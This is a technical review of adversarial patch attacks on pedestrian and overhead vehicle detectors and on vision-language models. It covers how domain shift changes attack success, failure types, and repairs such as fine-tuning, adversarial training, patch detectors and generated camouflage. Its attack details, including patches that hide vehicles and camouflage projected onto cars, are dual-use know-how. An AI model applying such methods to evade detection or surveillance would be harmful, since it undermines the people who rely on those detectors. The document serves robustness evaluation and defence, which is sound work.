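| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 27.6% | 57.7% | 35.4% | 1.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 90.3% | 20.1% | 39.7% | 20.2% | 39.7% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 86.7% | 55.2% | 15.4% | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 87.8% | 14.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 5.8% |

On Waymo, cASR rose for five models and fell for six. The two YOLO detectors have the same number of parameters and nearly the same clean accuracy, but one became more vulnerable to its patch and the other became much less vulnerable. A loss of clean accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will become more or less vulnerable.

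A lower cASR on Waymo doesn't necessarily mean that the model is harder to attack there. The team never optimised a patch on Waymo images, so the score depends on both the model's vulnerability and the patch's ability to transfer to new images. A new patch trained on street scenes might have succeeded against YOLO26s as often as before. Testing such a native patch, as recommended earlier for transfer tests, would separate the two explanations.

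Patch size in pixels may also have affected the results. The team shrank every image to 448 × 448 pixels for the vision-language models and 640 × 640 for the detectors. At those sizes, a person who takes up a tenth of the image's width is 45 or 64 pixels wide and wears a patch about 22 or 32 pixels wide, compared with 160 for the original pattern. Patches on distant pedestrians could lose fine detail they need, especially in the vision-language models' smaller images.

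A change in the detector's scores can also raise cASR. If a patch lowers every score by 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.5, a person who scores 0.9 in a familiar scene falls to 0.6 and is still detected, while one who scores 0.7 in an unfamiliar scene falls to 0.4 and is missed. The patch has the same effect on both scores, but the second was closer to the cut-off to begin with. Raising the cut-off also reduces this margin. On the original sources, raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the cASR of YOLO26s from 40.7% to 67.9%, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 increased that of Grounding DINO Tiny from 4.5% to 81.2%.

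The vision-language models have no such cut-off, but their results depend on the wording of the request. With the patch unchanged, three other wordings lowered InternVL3-2B's cASR from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%. A new wording could therefore change the result as much as the move to Waymo did. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest cASR on the original sources, at 9.2%, but reached 42.7% with one of the other wordings.

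These results come from a preprint about pedestrians seen from street level. The patches were white-box and digital, and were never printed or photographed. The study used only one patch per model, so it can't show how much of each change came from chance in how that patch was made.

### InternVL3-2B on Waymo

InternVL3-2B's cASR fell by 22 percentage points on Waymo, even though the model found the person in only about 20% of the images under attack. Only 305 of the 999 images passed the grey-patch control, and the adversarial patch broke 108 of those (35.4%), leaving 197.

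On the original sources, the detector found the person in about 95% of images without a patch. If roughly as many passed the control, a cASR of 57.7% would leave it correct on about 40% of all images under attack. Its accuracy under attack was therefore about half as high on Waymo, even though the patch caused failures in a smaller share of the control set. The adversarial pattern did not cause most of the failures on Waymo.

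Both figures are useful. cASR measures the damage that the pattern adds, while the 20% is the end-to-end accuracy, the share of all objects that the model finds when an attacker is present. The difference is even clearer for MiniCPM-V 4.6, which had a cASR of just 9.6% on Waymo. Its control set had only 366 images, so under attack it can have found the person in little more than 33% of all the images.

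Control accuracy must be measured separately because clean accuracy is a poor substitute. MiniCPM-V 4.6 found the person in 51.1% of the clean images, or about 510. Using 510 instead of the control count of 366 would put its accuracy under attack at 46%.

InternVL3-2B succeeded on 305 images with the grey patch but on only about 276 without a patch (27.6% clean accuracy). The grey patch must therefore have helped in at least 29 images, perhaps because a plain square draws the model's attention to a small, distant figure. If the adversarial patch failed to give the same help, cASR would record a successful attack on a person whom the model also misses without a patch. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only images that the model gets right both without a patch and with the grey patch.

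A control set also changes with the domain. When a model's clean accuracy drops, the images it still gets right are probably the easier ones, with large and clearly visible people, and these may be harder to attack. Comparing objects of similar size in the two domains would show how much of a fall in cASR comes from this selection.

### From no box to a wrong box

Liang and colleagues classify each failure as an omission, where the model draws no box, a substitution, where it draws a box on the patch, or a displacement, where it draws a box on neither the person nor the patch. Omissions made up 98% of InternVL3-2B's failures on the original sources, but on Waymo 87% of its failures were wrong boxes, nearly all of them displacements. The two Grounding DINO detectors also shifted toward wrong boxes, while the closed-set detectors still failed mainly by omission.

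The study links the type of failure to how a model writes its answer. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin a box with a special marker, and the attack lowered the probability of that marker, so a successful attack usually left no box. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text. The attack rarely stopped them from answering, but it could move the coordinates. Their low cASR may therefore mean that the attack suited them poorly, and an attack designed to move boxes might do more harm.

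This account explains the results on the original sources better than those on Waymo, where InternVL3-2B used the same output format but mostly drew wrong boxes. On Waymo, 58% of PaliGemma 2-3B's failures were still omissions, so the study also overstates that model's change when it groups it with InternVL3-2B as having largely stopped failing by omission.

Liang and colleagues consider wrong boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because a system that receives no box can detect the failure, while a well-formed box in the wrong place may look correct. This holds in their test, where every picture contains exactly one person, but it is much less likely to hold for an overhead search. Nearly all of the Utah tiles described earlier contain no small vehicle, so an empty result is normal and wouldn't alert anyone to a hidden vehicle. A wrong box would at least lead an analyst to look at that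 tile.

The displacement group also covers errors of very different severity, from a box on the right person with an IoU of 0.45 to a box on a lamp post across the street. Small objects need more precise boxes to count as correct, so some of the new displacements on Waymo could be near misses on distant pedestrians. An evaluator can separate these two kinds of error with TIDE's IoU threshold of 0.1, which distinguishes badly placed boxes from false detections.

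Other tasks need different categories of error. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked models that compare two overhead images of one place and report what has changed. They distinguish hidden changes, invented changes and changes given the wrong type. The models could still locate the changed areas fairly well when their final answers were badly wrong. A detector that keeps finding vehicles but misclassifies them under attack would show a similar pattern.

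### Whether robustness in one domain predicts robustness in another

Ranking the eleven models by cASR on the original sources and again on Waymo gives a rank correlation of about 0.75, where 1 would mean the same order. YOLO11s was the most vulnerable in both rankings, and MiniCPM-V 4.6 and LFM2.5-VL-3B were the two least vulnerable in both, while YOLO26s moved from second to sixth. The order partly carries over, but eleven models are too few to conclude more than that.

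*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the question on a much larger scale, with about 60,700 evaluations of 706 image classifiers, nearly all of which had some form of adversarial training. The team measured each classifier's accuracy under attack on the original test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then on changed versions, which included newly collected photographs and images with added blur, noise, fog or compression. For most of these changes, a straight line relating robustness on the original images to robustness on the changed images explained more than 90% of the variation between classifiers.

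The line fitted less well for noise, fog and changes of contrast, and some classifiers fell far from it. With the HAT training method, robustness fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9. Overhead domains often differ in haze and sensor noise, so the trend may be least reliable for the changes that matter most in evaluating overhead detectors.

By extending the lines, the team estimated that even a classifier with perfect robustness on the original images would average only 66% on changed CIFAR-10 images and 43% on changed ImageNet images. These estimates extrapolate well beyond any existing classifier.

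The published scores show the floor effect again. The table compares the top CIFAR-10 classifier with one that ranked 111th on the original images. "Changed images" gives the average over all the changed versions.

| Classifier | Images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost to the attack | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked 1st | Original | 93.2% | 70.7% | 22.5 | 24% |
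| | Changed | 76.0% | 44.4% | 31.6 | 42% |
| Ranked 111th | Original | 83.3% | 43.3% | 40.0 | 48% |
| | Changed | 64.9% | 25.3% | 39.6 | 61% |

The attack lowered the lower-ranked classifier's accuracy by the same number of points on both sets of images, but the share of correct answers it overturned rose from 48% to 61%. Li, Wang and colleagues also conclude that more robust classifiers lose more of their robustness when conditions change, citing average losses across changed images and unfamiliar attacks of 30 points for the top classifier and 18 for the bottom one. As a share of each classifier's original robustness, the losses are almost equal, at 43% and 42%.

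In all of these tests, the attacker computed a new alteration for each changed image, so poor transfer could not protect the model. That probably explains why the results are more uniform than those of the street-scene study. The share of right answers lost also rose in all eight comparisons that Alhamoud and colleagues made with adversarially trained classifiers. On all four of their datasets, whichever of two training methods was more robust in the source domain was also more robust in the unseen domain. Visual similarity between domains was a poor guide to how well robustness carried over, so an evaluator can't estimate this by comparing the images alone.

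The prediction works only between measures of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, Li, Wang and colleagues found no clear relation between clean accuracy on one set of images and robustness on another. Robustness to faint changes was also little help in predicting robustness to several other kinds of attack, such as small distortions of shape. The benchmark did not include patches, so its results are no reason to assume that a model that resists faint changes will also resist a patch.

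The largest study of detectors, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), found no such relation, but it tested attacks and image corruptions separately. It attacked 61 detectors on ordinary images, then measured their accuracy on unattacked images with blur, fog and similar corruptions. Detectors with higher clean accuracy did better on the corrupted images, but resistance to attack did not correlate with resistance to corruption. Because the benchmark never attacked the corrupted images, it can't show whether a detector's resistance to attack carries over to them.

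Even the lack of correlation is weak evidence, because the main measure is each detector's worst mAP over all the corruptions. Nearly every detector failed completely on a few corruptions, including two kinds of motion blur, so all the scores were close to zero and there was little variation in which to detect a correlation. The study acknowledges that these low scores hardly allow conclusions, though it reports consistent findings when using averages. It also used general-purpose attacks, which may miss weaknesses specific to detectors.

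### The figures to report

An evaluator needs to run the same images with no patch, with the control patch and with the adversarial patch. InternVL3-2B's results on Waymo illustrate the figures calculated from these runs.

| Figure | How to calculate it | InternVL3-2B on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Found with no patch / all images | 276 / 999 = 27.6% |
| Control accuracy | Found with the control patch / all images | 305 / 999 = 30.5% |
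| cASR | Found with the control but not with the adversarial patch / found with the control | 108 / 305 = 35.4% |
| End-to-end accuracy | Found with the adversarial patch / all images | At least 197 / 999 = 19.7% |
| Type of failure | Share of the control set with each kind of error | No box 4.6%, box elsewhere 29.5%, box on the patch 1.3% |

The end-to-end figure is a minimum because the model may have found a few more people in images that failed the control. Overhead images usually contain many objects, so the evaluator should count objects rather than images, and also report the number of wrong class names and the number of false boxes per square kilometre.

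Each figure should be reported alongside the same figure for the familiar domain, broken down by class. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines from drones and ground robots, found that detectors ranked differently on familiar and unfamiliar sites, and that detectors with similar mAP could make different errors. A small control set also makes cASR uncertain. With 305 images, the 95% range around InternVL3-2B's cASR of 35.4% is about 30% to 41%. With 30 images, it would be about 18% to 53%.

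## Repairing the detector, and checking what the repair does to robustness

After repairing a detector, an evaluator can again measure its clean accuracy, cASR and end-to-end accuracy on the new imagery. Published studies seldom repeat all three measurements. Studies that adapt detectors to new regions mostly report only clean accuracy, and studies that harden detectors mostly attack them on images like the training images. A repair could therefore recover lost accuracy but leave the detector as easy to attack as before, or easier, without anyone noticing.

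### Resampling and local labels

The easiest repair is to resize the new images so that objects cover as many pixels as they did in the detector's training images. The desert video's resolution is roughly estimated at 0.08 m per pixel, so its frames would have to shrink to 27% of their original width to match xView's GSD of 0.30 m.

Little evidence shows how much accuracy resizing alone recovers. Fang and colleagues rescaled their DOTA images to 12.5 cm per pixel and rejected any whose GSD was unknown or coarser than 15 cm, but they reported scores only after this step. Matching the GSD was clearly not enough, since the Faster R-CNN trained on these images still scored only 0.525 on Utah.

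Resizing may weaken a printed patch, because the 1.2 m print from the desert test would span only 4 pixels at 0.30 m per pixel. It could also help an attacker by returning a larger patch to the scale they optimised it for. The desert team gives one example of a patch that failed after slight shrinking, which is too little evidence to count resizing as a defence.

Fine-tuning takes more work because someone has to label local images. The August 2025 study *VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer under Source-Free Constraints for Remote Sensing Object Detection* measured how much it helps when a detector trained on xView is applied to DOTA, with three classes. All the detectors in the table use DINO, a transformer-based design. The scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the teacher-student rows are explained below.

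| Training after xView | DOTA tiles with labels | Airplane | Storage tank | Ship | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.635 | 0.332 | 0.570 | 0.512 |
| Teacher and student | None | 0.727 | 0.489 | 0.604 | 0.607 |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 0.696 | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| Fine-tuning | 5% | 0.819 | 0.639 | 0.658 | 0.705 |
| Fine-tuning | 10% | 0.844 | 0.691 | 0.681 | 0.738 |
| Teacher and student | 5% | 0.887 | 0.705 | 0.637 | 0.746 |
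| VG-DETR, the study's own method | 5% | 0.901 | 0.733 | 0.686 | 0.775 |
| Full training | 100% | 0.948 | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.823 |

Labelling 1% of the tiles closed 43% of the gap between the unadapted and the fully trained detector, and labelling 10% closed 73%. Detection of storage tanks improved the most from the first 1%. But the study drew the labelled tiles at random from the whole DOTA training set, so they came from many places. The same number of tiles from one airport would probably improve the detector less.

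A few labelled images also helped a lot when a ship detector moved from optical to radar images. The radar dataset has 1,160 images, so 10% of its training set is at most 116. Fine-tuning on that 10% gave an mAP of 0.735, compared with 0.551 for 1%.

The study did not attack any of these detectors, but the desert experiment suggests that good local accuracy doesn't make a detector robust. In that experiment, even the detector trained on very similar footage lost most of its mAP to a small digital patch.

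### Adapting without target labels

Two families of methods try to use new images that nobody has labelled. One family aligns features with a domain discriminator, a small network that looks at the detector's internal features and guesses which dataset an image came from. It does the same job as the domain classifier used to estimate the Ben-David divergence, except that here the detector trains against it. The discriminator learns to guess well, while the detector's feature layers learn to lower this total:

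detection loss on source images − w × discriminator's loss on both sets of images

The weight w sets how strongly training pushes the detector to confuse the discriminator. If the discriminator does no better than chance, the estimated divergence is zero. Researchers often call this method adversarial adaptation, although it involves no attacker.

Alignment can lower accuracy when the classes have different frequencies in the two domains. For example, tiles with small vehicles are much rarer in the Utah images than in DOTA. To make the features from the two domains indistinguishable, the network may have to give some empty Utah tiles the features of tiles with vehicles, or discard features that help it find vehicles. Either change would raise the joint error, which is another term in the Ben-David bound.

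Fang and colleagues tested five methods that need no target labels, some based on alignment and others on restyled images or teacher-student training. They adapted detectors from New Zealand and from DOTA to Utah, and in nine of the ten comparisons the adapted detector did worse than an unadapted one of the same design. The largest loss was for a Faster R-CNN trained on New Zealand, which fell from 0.531 to 0.290. The one gain came from restyling DOTA images to look like Utah, which raised YOLOv5 from 0.576 to 0.608. The team was comparing these methods with its own, so better settings might have helped them, but losses in nine of ten cases are a strong reason to check such a method before using it.

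Teacher-student training starts with two copies of the trained detector. The teacher looks at a lightly altered target image and returns boxes. The method keeps the boxes that score above a threshold and treats them as labels, called pseudo-labels. The student then has to predict those boxes from a more heavily altered version of the same image. After each step, the teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's:

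new teacher weights = 0.999 × old teacher weights + 0.001 × student weights

At this rate, the share of the original weights in the teacher halves about every 700 steps. The slow average smooths out brief errors, but lasting errors reinforce themselves, because when the student learns from a false box, the teacher becomes more likely to predict it again.

Teacher-student training without labels raised mAP from 0.512 to 0.607 when a detector trained on xView was adapted to DOTA. The score peaked early in training and then collapsed. Without labelled target images, a user cannot reliably tell when to stop, so the method still needs a labelled test set. Adding labels for 5% of the tiles kept training stable.

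VG-DETR builds on the version with labels. It uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to check boxes with middling scores. If a box's features closely resemble those of labelled objects in the predicted class, the method keeps the box as a pseudo-label. VG-DETR is "source-free" in the sense that it no longer needs the xView images, but its main score of 0.775 depends on DOTA labels. Most of the improvement over 0.512 came from fine-tuning on those labels (0.193). Unlabelled images added 0.041, and DINOv2 added 0.029.

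Part of that last gain may come from tuning, because the study compared settings on the same DOTA validation images it used for its final scores. Rescuing uncertain boxes raised mAP by 0.019 at a lower score limit of 0.3, but by only 0.002 at 0.4.

None of these adaptation experiments included an attack. The closest evidence comes from *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, in which Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers adapted with five methods on four benchmarks. Accuracy on the target domain fell severely in every case. They then added ordinary adversarial training on the unlabelled target images, which improved accuracy under attack only a little and lowered clean accuracy considerably.

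Their explanation starts from an inequality, which simplifies to:

error on attacked images ≤ disagreement between attacked and clean predictions + error on clean images

A model's prediction on an attacked image can be wrong only if it differs from the prediction on the clean image or if the clean prediction was already wrong. Training without labels can reduce the disagreement between the two, but it can't directly check whether the clean predictions are correct. A classifier that makes the same prediction for every image would have no disagreement and still be useless. Huang and colleagues therefore adapt a model first, freeze it, and train a second model to match the frozen model's clean predictions even on attacked images. They report better robustness with little loss of clean accuracy. Their attacks were faint changes to whole inputs, and nobody seems to have tried the same order of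 training on an overhead detector against patch attacks.

### Synthetic images of the new region

A third approach generates labelled pictures that resemble the new region. *Synthetic Data for Object Detection* (Fang, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes this method, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025. The method needs full labels for the old region, but for the new region it needs only a label on each tile showing whether the tile contains a vehicle.

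The team first fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, on tiles from both regions. As it generates a picture, the program computes attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture relates to each word of the prompt. The map for "car" is bright where the cars are. The team adds maps for two learned words, one that also stands for cars and one that stands for the background.

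These maps carry less colour and texture than the pictures, so they differ less between regions. The team uses them to transfer the labels:

1. An ordinary detector trained on the old region finds the cars in synthetic pictures of that region.
2. A second detector learns to find the same cars from the attention maps alone.
3. The second detector labels the maps of synthetic pictures of the new region.
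4. A final detector trains on those pictures and labels, and the team tests it on real images.

The table gives average precision on real Utah tiles. According to Fang, the test tiles come from one of seven areas in Utah, and the images used for adaptation come from the other six.

| Detector | New Zealand, unadapted | New Zealand, adapted | DOTA, unadapted | DOTA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
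| Faster R-CNN | 0.531 | 0.693 | 0.525 | 0.755 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.632 | 0.688 | 0.576 | 0.685 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.629 | 0.754 | 0.714 | 0.757 |
| ViTDet | 0.557 | 0.720 | 0.504 | 0.671 |

All eight detectors improved, with gains of 0.043 to 0.230. Much of the gain seems to come from knowing which tiles contain vehicles. Two older methods that use the same marks raised Faster R-CNN to between 0.618 and 0.683, so the synthetic pictures added 0.06 to 0.07 beyond the better of the two. The quality of the transferred labels also matters. With only the map for the word "car", the YOLOv5 from New Zealand scored 0.621 after adaptation, slightly less than with none.

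Each mark is quick to make, but the Utah training set has 2.1 million tiles. The published comparisons vary the attention maps and label filtering but not the number of marked tiles, so it is unknown how few would be enough. The method also has trouble with vehicles close together, because their attention maps merge.

The other half of the thesis uses image generation to attack detectors by repainting vehicles to blend into their surroundings. Fang reports that the camouflage fooled detectors on the New Zealand images and transferred to models the attack had not used. In a physical test, the team projected the camouflage onto 3D-printed cars. The thesis lists no test of the camouflage on the detectors adapted to Utah, although the same laboratory had both.

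### Adversarial training

None of the repairs so far targets attacks directly. Adversarial training does, by attacking the model during its own training. For each batch of images, the trainer computes the change δ that does the most harm within the allowed limits, then updates the weights θ to give the right answer anyway:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

For a patch, δ can take any value but only within a small region. The inner search makes training several times slower than usual.

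The model also tends to lose accuracy on clean (unattacked) images. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that ordinary models rely on fragile features, a model that has to ignore those features loses information that would have helped on clean images. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) cites drops in clean accuracy of up to 20% for classifiers and a 36% drop in clean mAP for one hardened detector.

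Hardening can reduce clean accuracy more in an unfamiliar domain. In Alhamoud and colleagues' tests on camera-trap images of animals, hardening lowered clean accuracy in the unseen domain by 16.6 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 4.0 points. The hardened classifier for everyday objects performed much better.

Wang and colleagues try to avoid this drawback with ARMOR, a training method for an aerial car detector with fewer than 1,000 local training images. ARMOR uses random patches instead of optimised ones, so it is not adversarial training in the strict sense. It begins with normal fine-tuning. Next, it blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts a new random patch on each car, so that the detector learns to recognise cars from the parts still visible. Finally, it mixes the original images back in, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds might report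 any visible region as a car.

The team attacked the detectors with patches on car roofs, using Du and colleagues' approach. The attacker knew only the publicly available model in one test, and knew the defence and its weights in another. ARMOR kept the detector's confidence in unpatched cars above 0.90, and kept its confidence under attack up to 0.32 higher than the best earlier defences did. Tests with printed patches supported the result.

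Confidence is an incomplete measure because it doesn't count false boxes, the error that black backgrounds might be expected to cause. The main experiments also use a single fixed camera above a street, so they show that a detector can be hardened with little local data, but not that it would resist patches elsewhere. A limited search found no study that hardened an overhead detector and then attacked it on a second dataset.

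### What happened to hardened deepfake detectors on a second dataset

The nearest substitute is *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, in which Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) extended the DUMB scheme to detectors that classify a picture of a face as genuine or fake. They trained five designs on the FaceForensics++ dataset and tested them on it and on Celeb-DF-V2, whose fakes were made by a different method. They used three attacks, each of which could change a colour value by at most 9 levels out of 255. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, PGD takes several, and FPBA also alters the image's frequencies. For the hardened versions of the detectors, a fifth of the training images had been attacked.

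The table gives the average success rate of the three attacks, in percent. "Same design" means the attack came from an unhardened model of the same design as the target.

| Attacks used in training | First dataset, same design | First dataset, other design | Second dataset, same design | Second dataset, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
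| PGD | 20.2 | 34.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, made on all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

Training on all three attacks cut their success rate to nearly zero on the first dataset but raised it from 53.0% to 59.1% on the second. Testing only on familiar images would have made the defence look almost perfect.

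Tests on clean images did not reveal a problem. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine picture. On the first dataset, AUC was 0.954 before hardening and between 0.943 and 0.955 afterward. On the second, it rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. The usual drop in clean accuracy may be missing because four fifths of the training images were unaltered.

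The study's other measure, the attack mitigation rate, is misleading on the second dataset. It is meant to give the relative fall in attack success, but it shows a 10.3% improvement for PGD training even though average success rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. The published figures match a calculation that compares the average success of three attacks on the hardened detectors with the success of PGD alone on the original detectors, which was 65.1%. Comparing the three-attack averages for both gives a deterioration of about 10%. For FPBA training, the same mismatch produces a reported deterioration of 4.4%, although average success fell from 53.0% to 47.5%.

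Two features of the experiment limit what the table shows about robustness. Serrano and colleagues made all the attacks on the original detectors, so even the 1.1% is for an old attack against a new model. An attacker who optimised against the hardened detector would probably do better. The success rate also counts every attacked picture that the detector gets wrong, including those it would have got wrong without the attack. Clean performance was much lower on the second dataset, so some of the 48% to 66% there is ordinary error. A cASR would have separated that error from the effect of the attack.

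The result carries over to overhead detection only in part. A hardened overhead detector also learns from attacks made on one set of images, and could learn to resist those patterns only in those scenes. But deepfake detectors look for faint traces left by editing software, which a faint attack can easily disturb, whereas a car remains visible around a patch. The study also didn't involve bounding boxes, small objects or patches. In OODRobustBench, Li, Wang and colleagues found that robustness mostly carried over between versions of the same image collections, so the failure on faces is not a general rule. That failure is a good reason to test a hardened overhead detector on a second dataset, but it doesn't help predict the score.

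### Detecting the patch itself

Another defence leaves the vehicle detector unchanged and runs a second detector to find patches. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten patches from two earlier studies, at random sizes and positions, onto 1,667 satellite tiles from RarePlanes, a dataset of aircraft. A patch detector trained on these tiles reached an F1 of 0.999 on 1,029 test images.

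The score is so high partly because the detector was trained on all ten patches. In Van Etten's VisDrone test, a patch detector almost completely missed two black-and-white patches that were not in its training set. One of them was also the most harmful of all 24 patches to the vehicle detector. Van Etten attributes the failure largely to the two patches' lack of colour. But two training patches have "gray" in their names, as do four new ones that the detector found fairly well, so colour may not be the full explanation.

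An attacker faces a trade-off because larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find. On average, the patch detector's F1 was 24% higher than the vehicle detector's F1 on clean images.

Van Etten tested each patch detector on the dataset that supplied its training images, so its accuracy on a new domain is unknown. Accuracy may well fall, because a pasted patch has sharp edges and full detail, while a printed one filmed from the air may be a blur 16 pixels wide. A detector trained on images without solar panels, sports courts or painted roofs may also mistake them for patches. One false alarm per thousand tiles would mean about 270 false alarms in the Utah test set, which may contain no patches. To check for these problems, an evaluator can test the detector with known and unknown patches on both familiar and new images, and count the alarms on new images without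 patches.

Wang and colleagues point out that a patch detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker can design a patch to evade it. Some alternatives use no neural network and instead look for regions with unusually high entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are. They still need an entropy threshold, and one that suits desert would probably cause many false alarms over a crowded harbour.

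### An order of decisions for a deployment

The work should start with a labelled test set from the new domain, because every repair above can fail without one. The set should cover several scenes not used in training. The evaluator can then try resizing, which takes minutes, and keep it if the score rises.

Fine-tuning is the next choice if accuracy is still too low and the local images contain enough examples of the classes that matter. A hundred or so labelled images from varied scenes are a reasonable start. Teacher-student training can then use the unlabelled images as well. If vehicles are so rare that drawing boxes is impractical, a plausible alternative is to label each tile by whether it contains one and to generate synthetic images. Adaptation with no target labels is worth keeping only if it beats the unadapted detector on the test set.

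Any hardening should come after adaptation, as Huang and colleagues recommend. The evaluator then has to make new patches against the repaired detector, since an old patch may fail only because the weights have changed. If the repair raises clean accuracy but lowers end-to-end accuracy under attack, the choice between the original and repaired detectors depends on whether anyone has a motive to place patches in the scene. The repaired detector is probably better for counting cars after a flood, but it may not be for monitoring a military site.

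Restricting use makes sense when the remaining errors follow a pattern. A detector that finds vehicles but confuses their types can report only "vehicle". One that fails above a certain GSD, or in one kind of scene, can be limited to the conditions in which it passed. If patches still hide many vehicles, users shouldn't treat an empty result as evidence that a site is empty.

A person should review an image if a box's length in metres doesn't fit its class, if the patch detector raises an alarm, or if the image comes from a sensor or region that the tests didn't cover. Low scores can't be the only trigger for review, because the object detector may give a wrong class a high score, and a successful patch can leave no box to score.

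Reviewing a random sample of empty results catches few missed vehicles when vehicles are rare. Only 0.6% of the Utah test tiles contain a vehicle, so a reviewer who checked 300 random tiles would expect to see fewer than two with vehicles, even if the detector had missed every vehicle. It is better to choose tiles where vehicles are likely, such as those showing roads, car parks and sites that an opponent would want to hide.
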